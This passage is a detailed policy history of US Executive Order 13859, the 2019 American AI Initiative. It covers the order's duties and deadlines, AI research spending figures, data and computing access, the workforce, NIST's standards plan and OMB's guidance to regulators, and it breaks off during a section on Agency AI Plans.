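# The American AI Initiative: Executive Order 13859 and its influence on US AI policy

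## The order of February 2019: origins and contents

The American AI Initiative is a US government strategy for keeping the country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on February 11, 2019, when he signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He directed federal agencies to favor AI in their research budgets, open government data and computers to researchers, plan for technical standards, guide regulators and train workers. He also called for a plan, possibly a secret one, to protect the American advantage in AI from rival countries. The order placed no new duties on private companies. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to government.

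### What the order could and could not do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct how agencies use the powers they already have, but not to create a power that neither the Constitution nor a statute supplies, or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A later president can revoke it by signing another order. Trump cited no particular statute for this order, only the usual reference to his authority under the Constitution and the laws.

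Section 10 limits the order. Agencies had to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency with no money for a task had a lawful reason to leave it undone. The section also rules out any right enforceable against the government, so a university waiting for a dataset could not sue under the order to get it from the agency that held it.

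Such clauses are standard in presidential directives, but they mattered here because the order brought no new money. A Stanford study of how agencies carried out the order and two related laws, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), still treats the order as binding law. That is right within the executive branch, since agency heads answer to the president, but in practice enforcement depended on whether the White House kept pressing agencies to comply.

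### Background, 2016 to 2018

Much of the agenda was older than the order. The Obama administration published a national strategic plan for AI research in October 2016, and the Trump administration revised it. The revision, the National Science & Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), came out in June 2019.

China's State Council had issued a national plan in July 2017 to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, the Associated Press report of the signing, O'Brien (2019) noted that the initiative followed pledges of large investments by China and other countries.

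In 2017 Trump became the first president to make AI a research priority of his administration, according to *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the first-year report by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). On May 10, 2018, the White House held a summit on AI for American industry, with more than 100 officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders. They split into groups to discuss research, the workforce, regulatory barriers and uses of AI in particular sectors. OSTP credits the talks that followed with shaping the national strategy, and the order has a section each on research, the workforce and regulation. Also in May 2018, the White House chartered the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior agency officials, under the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science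 policy across government.

Several of the order's tasks built on existing processes. Section 4 refers agencies to the research priorities memoranda that OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and regulation, were already issuing. Section 5 ties the work on data to a goal in the President's Management Agenda of March 2018. This makes the order's effect hard to isolate, because an agency that spent more on AI in 2020 may have been following a priority that predated the order.

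### Five principles and six objectives

Trump's starting point in the order was that the United States already led the world in AI research and deployment. The stated policy was to "sustain and enhance" that position, under five principles. The country must:

- drive technological breakthroughs across government, industry and universities;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment;
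- train workers to develop and apply AI;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values";
- promote an international environment that supports American research and opens markets to American AI industries, while keeping critical technology from rivals.

The principles are addressed to the country at large. The six objectives in section 2 are narrower, because particular agencies had to pursue them, and each one has a set of tasks later in the text:

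- sustained investment in AI research and development (section 4);
- better access to federal data, models and computing (section 5);
- fewer barriers to the use of AI (section 6);
- technical standards that limit vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities (also section 6);
- training for researchers, users and workers, including federal workers (section 7);
- an action plan to protect the American advantage (section 8).

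The order's principles and objectives do not quite match. One principle includes opening foreign markets, but no objective is devoted to it, and the order gave no agency a related task. The order lists public trust among its aims for standards and gives it as the reason OMB had to publish a draft of its guidance to regulators, but it did not require anyone to measure trust or report on it.

### Who had to do what

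The Select Committee coordinated the initiative, and its co-chairs decided which bodies counted as "implementing agencies". Section 3 describes these as agencies that conduct basic AI research, develop and deploy AI, provide educational grants, "and regulate and provide guidance". Any one of these activities seems to have been enough, since later sections single out implementing agencies that "also" fund research or "also" have regulatory powers. Read literally, though, the "and" would require an agency to do all of them, which few could. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the Select Committee which agencies were on the list and got no answer, so an outsider could not be sure which agencies were in breach of some duties.

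Other duties applied whether or not an agency was on the list. Every agency had to review its data and models to find ways to give outside researchers more access. The Departments of Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Energy, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation, had to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers "to the extent appropriate".

Nine tasks had a deadline that ran from the day of signing. The due dates below come from counting forward from February 11, 2019.

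| Due date | Responsible | Task | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 (90 days) | OMB Director | Publish a notice asking the public which federal data and models need better access or quality | 5(a)(i) |
| May 12, 2019 | OMB, with the Select Committee | Investigate barriers to access and limits on data quality | 5(a)(i) |
| May 12, 2019 | Select Committee | Send recommendations on AI education and workforce to the NSTC's education committee | 7(b) |
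| June 11, 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | 5(a)(ii) |
| June 11, 2019 | National security adviser | Give the president the action plan to protect the US advantage | 8(b) |
| August 10, 2019 (180 days) | Agencies | Consider ways to improve priority data, and identify what resources that would take | 5(a)(iii) |
| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | 5(c) |
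| August 10, 2019 | OMB Director | Issue a memorandum to agencies on regulating AI | 6(a) |
| August 10, 2019 | Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Issue a plan for federal work on AI standards | 6(d) |

Two more deadlines depended on other events. Each year, agencies that fund AI research had to identify the programs concerned and estimate spending on each within 90 days of receiving their appropriations. Regulators had 180 days from the date of OMB's memorandum to send OMB their plans for following it. If OMB had issued the memorandum on its own deadline, those plans would have been due on February 6, 2020.

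The order introduces nearly every duty with "shall", but the duties differ according to the verb that follows. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, "shall issue" a standards plan, and section 6 requires the plan to cover the government's priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership. Anyone can check whether the plan exists, when it appeared and whether it covers those points.

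Under the order, heads of research agencies "shall consider" AI a research priority, as far as that suits each agency's work. This wording required no action beyond consideration. Agencies also had to budget for AI, but the order set no figure or minimum, only that the amount be "appropriate for this prioritization". Section 7 likewise says that agencies awarding educational grants "shall consider" AI a priority within existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens where the law allowed it. By August 10, agencies had only to "consider methods" of improving their data.

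Lawrence and colleagues had this problem when they tried to check compliance line by line. They sorted the duties into those with a deadline, those with something to complete but no deadline, and continuing ones with neither a deadline nor a concrete product. Where the wording was ambiguous, they interpreted it in the agencies' favor.

### A definition of AI that does not define AI

Section 9 of the order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which it says include research on core techniques, prototype systems, applications, supporting architecture, and the infrastructure, data sets and standards for AI. This definition is circular and describes a category of spending, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether a given piece of software is AI.

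The drafters probably wrote the definition with section 4 in mind, which requires agencies to add up what they spend. A broad list of things to count is useful for that, although two agencies could still disagree about what belongs on it. The definition is almost useless for section 6, because a regulator reviewing its powers over "applications of AI" needs to know which products are in question, and federal investments are not products that anyone regulates. Substituting the definition into the phrase "barriers to the use of AI technologies" produces nonsense. Everyone presumably read the term in its ordinary sense, but the order left each agency to decide what that sense covered.

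### Why sources count different pillars

Accounts differ on whether the initiative has five pillars or six. The order itself does not use the word "pillar". The counts come from the publicity around the order, and the White House gave inconsistent numbers even on the day of signing.

The White House press release, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists "five key areas of emphasis": research, resources such as data and computing, governance standards, the workforce, and international engagement together with protecting the American advantage. These roughly match the order's six objectives, with regulation and technical standards merged. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists six "highlights". It combines research with data and computing, keeps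 regulation and standards separate, and adds an item on "a responsible approach to AI".

OSTP staff used a version closer to the legal text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington research and advocacy group, obtained a set of their slides under the Freedom of Information Act (EPIC, 2021). The slides contain a six-part summary of the order that matches its objectives one for one, including the action plan on protection.

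The list changed in substance a year after the signing. The 2020 report by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) again had six headings: research, resources, barriers to innovation, workforce, international environment, and trustworthy AI in government services. Protecting the American advantage was no longer a heading and appeared only in half a sentence under the international one. The heading on government use of AI was new. OSTP presented this use as something the initiative had directed agencies to pursue, but none of the order's six objectives is about agencies using AI in their own services. The nearest provisions are the training of federal workers and a line asking the Select Committee to advise another council on modernizing federal technology. The idea was not new to OSTP, since another slide in the EPIC release, a general summary of the administration's AI policy,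 has a box for using AI to improve government services. OSTP seems to have added an existing theme to the initiative after the fact.

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier white paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho, uses "pillars" for three separate legal instruments: the order, a later executive order on government use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The six objectives in section 2 of the order are a better guide to what agencies had to do.

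### The protective half and its missing memorandum

The objectives were meant to serve "both promoting and protecting American advancements in AI". The text on protection refers to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" and, in one place, to "foreign adversaries", but it names no country. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, pointed this out the next day in *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019). But The Washington Times (2019) reported that the order was meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

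Section 8 made the president's national security adviser responsible for organizing the action plan, working with the OSTP director and the agencies that had received a companion directive. That directive was a National Security Presidential Memorandum titled "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies", also dated February 11, 2019. The plan could be classified in full or in part. Once the president approved it, the memorandum's recipients had to apply it to all their AI-related activities, "including those conducted pursuant to this order". So an agency preparing to open a dataset under section 5 might also have had to follow a protection plan that the researchers asking for the data could not read.

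The memorandum was probably issued. Trump cited it in the order by title and date, and LexBlog's *AI Update President Trump Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a legal summary from the day of signing, refers to it as new. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists it among first-term directives with the same title and date, but with "XX" in place of a number. If the numbers run in date order, it falls between 17 and 19. None of this is strong independent evidence, since the summary and the list could both have drawn on the order.

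No published text of the memorandum has come to light. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) explains that directives of this type have the same legal effect as executive orders, but the president need not publish them, and most of those from Trump's first term were still not public in October 2025. Without the text and its list of recipients, there is no way to tell which agencies the action plan bound. It is also not known whether the national security adviser delivered the plan by June 11, 2019, or at all. OSTP did not mention the plan in the summary of first-year achievements that opens its 2020 report.

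The memorandum's obscurity has led to mistakes. Lawrence and colleagues describe the sixth objective as developing a national security memorandum, but the objective was to develop an action plan under a memorandum that the order treats as already existing. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* called President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum the "first ever" on AI, which is true only if the 2019 memorandum does not count. In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which does not mention his own 2019 memorandum. EPIC notes that such directives stay in effect across administrations unless they provide otherwise or a later directive supersedes them, so the 2019 memorandum may still be in force.

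## Research money, data, computing and workforce: what followed

### Research: no new money, then a promise to double it

Many early critics of the order complained that it came with no money. O'Brien quoted Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought American research still led the world but that other countries, above all China, were investing more aggressively and closing the gap. Cornillie, in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding*, quoted Amir Husain, head of the Texas AI company SparkCognition, who objected that "there’s not a mention of a single cent in new funding". Vanian (2019), in *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, pointed out that France had promised nearly $1.85 billion by 2022 and Britain $1.3 billion over several years.

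The administration replied that appropriating money was up to Congress. That is correct, but it answers only part of the complaint, because a president can ask for more in the annual budget request. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy group, welcomed the order and wanted the president to request more money. He told Vanian that moving existing funds around would not make the initiative "transformative". Steve Harris of the contractor Dell EMC Federal put less weight on money. He told Cornillie that some agencies did not feel empowered to invest in new technology, and that a mandate from the top would help.

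Trump's budget request for fiscal 2021, published in February 2020, a year after the order, proposed to double nondefense spending on AI research by fiscal 2022. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* noted that presidents' budget requests are largely symbolic and that Congress often sets spending without much regard to them. OSTP director Kelvin Droegemeier suggested that private industry and universities could invest more in fields that the budget treated as lower priorities.

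### Counting AI research

A promise like this would have been hard to check in February 2019, because the government had no regular, agency-by-agency count of its AI research spending. The Obama White House had given only a single total, about $1.1 billion for unclassified AI research in 2015, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Cornillie reported Bloomberg Government's estimate that unclassified AI contracts alone came to about $592 million in fiscal 2018.

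The order told agencies to report their AI research spending through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD says its annual AI reporting began in response to the order. This reporting is the order's best-documented effect on research funding.

Agencies report one sum for research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine learning or machine vision, and another for AI work within projects mainly about something else, such as robots, cybersecurity or data management. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021), the second sum made up about a third of the nondefense request, $561.7 million out of $1,670.2 million. Agencies have to decide how much of a robotics grant, for example, counts as AI, so a large part of the total depends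 on their judgment.

The first total under the new system, published in September 2019, was $973.5 million for unclassified, nondefense research in fiscal 2020. This was the amount the administration had requested, not the amount Congress had provided. According to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), a reprint of an OSTP statement, this request was the baseline for the doubling.

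### Did spending double?

Each fiscal year has three figures: the president's request, the amount Congress enacted, and the actual spending agencies later reported. The table combines the OSTP statement with the 2021 supplement and its successor, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). It excludes pandemic and other supplemental money, which the supplements list separately.

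| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $973.5 million (baseline) | $1,118 million (estimate) | $1,426.0 million |
| 2021 | $1,502.5 million | $1,534.4 million | $1,753.7 million |
| 2022 | $1,670.2 million | $1,728.2 million | no separate nondefense figure |
| 2023 | $1,844.2 million | no separate nondefense figure | no separate nondefense figure |

Doubling the baseline would have required $1,947 million in fiscal 2022. Congress enacted $1,728.2 million, 78 percent more than the baseline but $219 million short of the target. The Biden administration's 2022 request was also below the target. It was 11 percent higher than Trump's 2021 request, but reaching the target would have required an increase of about 30 percent.

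Actual nondefense spending may have reached the target. Agencies have tended to report more AI spending after the year ends than the enacted figures showed. For 2022, the total including defense rose from $2,550.3 million enacted to $2,914.1 million actual, according to an earlier edition of the NITRD spending page. That page has no separate nondefense figure, but if the nondefense share was about 68 percent, as in the enacted figures, actual nondefense spending was roughly $1.97 billion, just over the target.

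Using the request as the baseline makes the increase look larger than it was, though. Agencies ended up reporting $1,426.0 million for fiscal 2020, nearly 50 percent more than the request. From that figure, spending grew by about 38 percent in two years if the estimate for 2022 is right, or by 21 percent using the enacted amount. Comparing actual spending with actual spending is fairer, and on that basis spending did not come close to doubling.

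It is also unclear how much of the growth was new research. The actual total for fiscal 2020 was $308 million higher than the August 2020 estimate, though Congress had not appropriated that sum for AI in the meantime. Either agencies put more of their general research budgets into AI than they had planned, or they identified more AI research in the work they were already funding.

At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the AI figure for fiscal 2021 similarly rose from $333.6 million in the 2021 supplement to $525.3 million in the following year's. That increase accounts for most of the rise in the government-wide total for fiscal 2021. NIH's figure for all its computing research, including AI, rose by only $146 million between the two supplements, so at least $45 million of the $192 million AI increase came from money that NIH had previously listed as other computing research. Some of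 that could be a real shift in what NIH funded, but relabeling seems at least as likely.

Some errors or changes went in the other direction. The 2022 supplement leaves the Department of Veterans Affairs out of its AI table and lists the department's $22.8 million for fiscal 2022 under advanced networks. The previous supplement had counted the department's spending as AI. Adding the department's spending back would not close the gap between the enacted amount and the target.

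The 2021 request seems to have affected agencies unevenly. In its February 2020 annual report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said the request included more than $850 million for AI at the National Science Foundation (NSF), an increase of over 70 percent. The enacted figure for NSF's AI research was $582.0 million, slightly less than NSF had spent the year before, though the request may have included education, which the later tables leave out. At the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the administration wanted $54 million more for core AI research, and the office's AI figure rose by about that much, from $66.2 million to $124.4 million.

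### The later totals include defense

The earlier figure of $973.5 million cannot be compared with the current NITRD totals, which are more than three times as large but include defense spending. The latest NITRD page lists $3,121.9 million in actual spending for fiscal 2023, $2,977.5 million enacted for 2024 and $3,316.1 million requested for 2025. Its introduction still describes the reporting as covering nondefense research, but its list of agencies includes several parts of the Defense Department. The National Science and Technology Council's 2022 supplement included defense spending and said that future comparisons would do so as well.

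On the wider count, actual spending rose about 30 percent, from $2,409.6 million in fiscal 2021 to $3,121.9 million in 2023. The enacted figure for 2024 was lower, but spending may not have fallen, since agencies had reported more than the enacted amount in each of the previous two years.

The reporting may be falling behind. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) came out in November 2024 and was still the newest one on the program's list in July 2026. The government has meanwhile started on a national AI research strategy to follow the earlier ones, and NITRD lists a request for public comments on it, published on April 29, 2025.

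### The AI research institutes

The government also links one new program, the National AI Research Institutes, to the order. NSF leads the institutes, each a group of universities and partners working on a theme such as agriculture, weather or the foundations of machine learning. In a note in its 2021 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council says the institutes' first year was fiscal 2020, "following" the order. An archived White House page lists them among the administration's achievements.

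By 2021, NSF and its partner agencies supported 18 AI research institutes. Funding for the institutes rose from $33.6 million in fiscal 2020 to $118.5 million in 2023, then fell to $69 million enacted for 2024. The institutes fit the order's instruction to give AI priority, but the order did not ask for them, so these figures are better evidence of timing than of cause.

### Data: a notice and 28 comments

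On July 10, 2019, about two months late, OMB published its notice asking the public about data and models across the federal government. The notice drew only 28 comments.

By February 2020, OSTP had listed the kinds of problems that kept outside researchers from using federal data. Some were practical, such as awkward formats, poor quality, the size of some datasets and the difficulty of finding them. Others involved privacy, security, intellectual property and knowing where the data came from. OSTP said that many agencies were working on the problem but gave only one example. NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let researchers use a large highway research dataset remotely. A year after the order, that remote access was not yet available.

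The order also gave OMB until June 11, 2019, to update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code. Inventories let researchers find out what data an agency holds so that they can ask for it. OSTP's report repeats the instruction to agencies to improve their inventories but does not mention any updated guidance from OMB. The 2020 action plan of the Federal Data Strategy, a wider program on how agencies manage data, included improving data and models for AI research as one of its 20 actions.

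The OPEN Government Data Act, which Trump had signed a month before the order, separately required OMB to issue guidance on comprehensive data inventories. OMB issued that guidance in January 2025, in a memorandum on carrying out the act, five and a half years after the order's deadline. It is hard to credit the order with much here, since the act would have required the guidance anyway. Cornillie also observed in 2019 that opening government data for AI had been federal policy since at least the Obama administration's 2016 strategy.

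### Computing: supercomputers and the cloud

The six agencies that had to favor AI on their high-performance computers could either give AI projects preference when allocating the computing time they controlled or reserve a block of time for them. OSTP reported that agencies were doing so, but it gave no figure for the share of computing time that went to AI before or after the order, so there is no way to tell whether the instruction changed anything. OSTP's example was a partnership between the Department of Energy and the National Cancer Institute to use the department's largest supercomputers for cancer research, which began in 2016, before the order.

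The Select Committee's report on cloud computing, due in August 2019, was a more definite task. In February 2020 agencies were still, in OSTP's account, exploring the obstacles. The committee published its recommendations in November 2020, 15 months late. It advised agencies to:

- run pilot projects on the use of commercial clouds for AI research;
- train researchers to use them;
- collect good practices for logging in across different providers;
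- publish good practices for moving work between cloud platforms.

These are modest proposals about making existing services easier to use. The committee did not propose a national computing facility.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) followed, at least as a pilot. It is meant to give academic researchers and students computing power, data and software that they could not otherwise afford. The idea clearly resembles section 5 of the order, and some of the same people worked on both. Lynne Parker, who co-signed OSTP's 2020 report on the initiative, later co-chaired the task force that planned the resource.

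However, NAIRR formally originated in Congress. Stanford researchers campaigned for a "national research cloud", and in June 2020, five months before the cloud report came out, members introduced a bill to create a task force. Congress then included the task force in the National AI Initiative Act. The cloud report therefore cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have helped prepare agencies for it.

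The task force delivered its plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, as an executive order by Biden had directed. The pilot combines computer time from federal agencies with credits and services that technology companies donate. It continued after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean and lasting operation to run the resource, and NSF asked for proposals for an operations center later that year. The request was a step toward a permanent service, but the full system in the task force's plan would cost far more than an operations center.

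### Workforce: fellowships and AI education

Under the order, agencies were to consider AI a priority in existing fellowship and service programs. These programs served people from high school students to early-career faculty, and included scholarships that students repay by working for the government. The order's preference for American citizens is unlikely to have changed much in some of them. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, for instance, was already open only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

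OSTP's 2020 report lists dozens of fellowships and training programs at eight agencies that supported people working on AI. Some are clearly relevant, such as an AI summer institute at the Department of Energy. Others are general programs in which a student might happen to use AI, such as the marine science fellowships of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The list does not show how many awards in any of these programs went to AI, or how many had gone to AI before the order, and it has no figures on citizenship.

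Anyone verifying the result would need those numbers, but the order did not require agencies to publish them. Agencies had to send plans each year to the Select Committee's co-chairs, an internal process.

Much of the rest of OSTP's account of the workforce describes measures that came before the order, including a 2017 memorandum committing $200 million in grants to science and computing education, a 2017 order on apprenticeships and a 2018 council on job training. In its 2021 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council put NSF's funding for AI education at $73.6 million, in addition to NSF's funding for AI research, but gave no earlier amount for comparison.

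Workers who might lose their jobs to AI got less attention. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Vanian on the day of signing that he wanted practical plans for automation and unemployment, including how to retrain displaced low-wage workers. The order's principles covered training for current workers, but making AI a priority in fellowships mostly helps students and researchers.

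Trump returned to the subject in April 2025 with the executive order "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". It was aimed at a much larger group, schoolchildren and their teachers, and its instructions were easier to check. It set up a White House task force on AI education and ordered a national student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. It also gave the Department of Education 90 days to issue guidance on using existing grants for AI in schools and directed the Department of Labor to seek more AI-related apprenticeships.

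Some of these products appeared quickly. The Department of Education sent out its guidance in July 2025, and the White House opened the student challenge in August. The 2025 order shares the main weakness of the 2019 order, since it relies on existing programs and brings no appropriation of its own. It also set no target for how much more students should learn about AI as a result, which is harder to measure than outputs such as a guidance letter or a competition.

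## Technical standards, guidance to regulators and the 2022 audit

### NIST's plan for technical standards

The Commerce Department met its deadline for a standards plan with a day to spare. NIST submitted the plan on August 9, 2019.

A technical standard is a document in which a recognized body sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use, after the participants reach consensus. It might define "robustness" for image-recognition software or describe how to test for it. In the United States, private organizations write most standards, and companies are free to ignore them. But if a regulator cites a standard in a rule, or a department writes one into a contract, the standard binds everyone the rule or contract covers.

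NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) bases the case for federal involvement largely on trade and safety. Companies that build to the same standards can sell in each other's countries without redesigning their products, but a national standard that foreign products cannot meet works as a trade barrier. NIST was concerned that some governments manage standards centrally to help their own industries, and that American companies could lose out if they and their government did not help write the standards.

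Nobody can check a claim about an AI system, including a claim that it is safe, without an agreed test. NIST quoted the Center for Data Innovation, which said that although the law may require a court to use a transparent process, no one can objectively judge whether a given system complies without a standard for what algorithmic transparency is and how to measure it. A standard written too early may reflect a poor understanding of the technology, and one written too late may come after the market has already settled on something else.

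The plan has nine focus areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. Some overlap, as NIST also counted safety as one aspect of trustworthiness. In 2019 every area except trustworthiness had some finished standards. NIST thought terminology, data and testing were ready for more work, but that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explaining a system's decisions, needed research first. It was even more cautious about ethics. The people it consulted agreed that standards should address ethical concerns, but it was not clear how to include them or whether the science was good enough.

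NIST described four levels at which an agency could engage with a standards project:

- monitoring, which means following the work from outside;
- participating, by commenting on drafts and making other contributions, perhaps as an observer on a committee;
- influencing, by supplying expertise and working directly with companies and foreign participants;
- leading, for instance by convening the group, editing the standard or serving on the standards body's board.

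The order also told NIST to identify the standards bodies that agencies should join. NIST deliberately gave none of them priority, because agencies have different needs and new projects keep starting. An appendix to its plan lists organizations working on AI, including a committee set up in 2017 by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. An agency with few staff to spare could use the list to see where work was going on, but not to decide which committee to join. The plan therefore arguably falls short of the order, although auditors later counted the task as complete.

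NIST recommended that agencies coordinate better and train staff in standards work, fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, expand partnerships with the private sector, and promote American priorities abroad while tracking what other governments do. It suggested lead agencies for many of the tasks but set no deadlines.

### From the plan to the AI Risk Management Framework

The House Appropriations Committee praised the plan and asked for a progress report within 180 days of the 2021 spending law. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, came about eight months late. By then the government had an AI standards coordinator, Elham Tabassi of NIST, and an interagency working group led by the coordinator had been meeting since April 2021.

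More than two years after the plan, the government had set up structures to coordinate work on AI standards, but agencies were doing little of that work directly. In their answers to a questionnaire from Tabassi's office, nearly all of them considered AI relevant to their work, and some wanted to do more on standards but lacked the resources.

Congress separately directed NIST, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, to write what became its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The act required the framework to be voluntary, to provide practices for building and assessing trustworthy systems, and to establish common definitions of properties such as safety, fairness and explainability. The framework groups an organization's tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Lawrence and colleagues call it helpful guidance but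 point out that it works only where organizations choose to adopt it.

NIST's 2019 plan helped prepare for the risk management framework by naming risk management as a focus area and recommending research on it. By 2022, NIST had also started projects on bias, security, explainability and user trust. But the order did not call for a framework. Congress legally required NIST to produce one.

Later administrations have kept using NIST in much the same way. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on it to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In 2025 NIST also began a pilot project to prepare "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can take over and finish. This approach resembles the 2019 advice to get involved early, when standards bodies make the main decisions about scope and leadership. In February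 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

### OMB's guidance to regulators

OMB was much slower than NIST. It issued its memorandum on regulating AI, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020, 465 days after the due date and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, nevertheless said the country was taking the lead in setting the "regulatory rules of the road" for AI, according to FedScoop's *‘Avoid a precautionary approach’ when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies*.

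*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) covers AI that companies and others develop and use outside the federal government. Russell Vought, OMB's director, addressed the memorandum to all executive agencies, including independent regulators. It uses a definition of AI from a 2018 defense law, which regulators could at least apply to a product, unlike the order's circular definition. The law's definition covers, among other things, systems that learn from data and systems that perform tasks requiring humanlike perception or planning.

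Within that definition, Vought focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks. This focus was reasonable in 2020, but it fits today's general-purpose models less well. A regulator can still use the memorandum to assess one application of such a model, like summarizing medical records, but it offers little help with a risk that comes from the model itself and appears in many applications at once.

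The ten principles in the memorandum are easier to follow in groups:

| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| What regulation should protect | Public trust; fairness and nondiscrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security |
| When and how strictly to regulate | Risk assessment and management; benefits and costs; flexibility |
| How agencies should work | Public participation; scientific integrity and information quality; interagency coordination |

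Many of these principles restate older rules for federal regulation, as Vought acknowledged. The memorandum's emphasis is more distinctive, since Vought told agencies that they "must avoid" needlessly hampering innovation but "should consider" AI's effects on discrimination, including whether it might reduce existing bias. Agencies also had to avoid a "precautionary approach" that "holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", so that society loses their benefits and the United States loses its lead.

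The warning against impossibly high standards is weaker than it first appears, because few people would defend such a standard. Vought also did not explain how an agency would recognize one. He accepted that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete, and he told agencies to match the strictness of their approach to the degree of risk. For higher-risk uses, they were to consider whether a backup system was available and how anyone would detect and correct a failure. In practice, regulators had to show a need for federal rules before proposing any.

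### Weighing an AI tool against the alternative

Vought wanted regulators to compare an AI tool with whatever people would use without it. Suppose a railroad regulator is considering software that looks for dangerous track defects in camera images. In this invented example, human inspectors miss 100 of 1,000 such defects a year, and the software would miss 60. Requiring the software to miss none would be the kind of precautionary approach Vought warned against, because the railroads would have to keep using inspectors, who miss more.

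The regulator then weighs costs and benefits. If each missed defect causes an average of $100,000 in damage and injuries, catching 40 more saves $4 million a year. If the software, including its false alarms, costs $2.5 million more than the present system, the net benefit is $1.5 million. On these numbers, the software falls under Vought's presumption that regulations "presumably should permit" AI where it lowers the risk that would otherwise exist.

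The regulator might still want a safeguard, such as requiring inspectors to review all the images. If the review cost $3 million a year and caught another 10 defects, a benefit worth $1 million, the rule would fail the cost-benefit test. A pilot program would be cheaper. The regulator could waive its normal inspection rule on a few lines for a year in exchange for data on the defects the software misses. It could also rely on a voluntary standard for testing such software on a common set of images. Vought told agencies to consider such steps where existing rules were sufficient or the benefits of a new one did not justify its costs.

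In practice, the first two numbers are hard to get. A regulator often does not know how many defects its inspectors miss, and the company selling the software has better data than the agency. A lower total can also hide a problem, because the software might miss fewer defects overall but more of a rare kind that derails trains. Vought told agencies to consider changes in the type of error and who gains and loses, but he gave no method for deciding when such a change outweighs a lower total.

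### State laws, and whether the memorandum still applies

Vought also wrote that agencies could in some cases use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stand in the way of a national market, but should consider leaving the matter alone where a uniform national standard was not essential. Only Congress can give an agency the power to override state law, so the passage granted none. Trump returned to the issue five years later in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

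Vought set no end date for the memorandum, and it outlasted the administration that issued it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still asking departments to comply in 2024, more than three years into Biden's term. The memorandum's status in 2026 is less certain. GAO counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI and 10 groups with an oversight role in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review published that September, so an agency trying to comply might have trouble working out which documents still applied.

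### The missing Agency AI Plans

Regulators had 180 days to prepare their plans, and OMB set the deadline for May 17, 2021, almost four months after Biden took office.

In its Agency AI Plan, each regulator had to list the laws that let it regulate AI, the information on AI that it collected from companies, and any legal limits on sharing that information. It also had to report the regulations that companies and others saw as barriers to AI, and the high-priority uses of AI within its remit. OMB also asked for planned regulations. Agencies had to post the plans on their websites, so outsiders could check whether each agency had published one.

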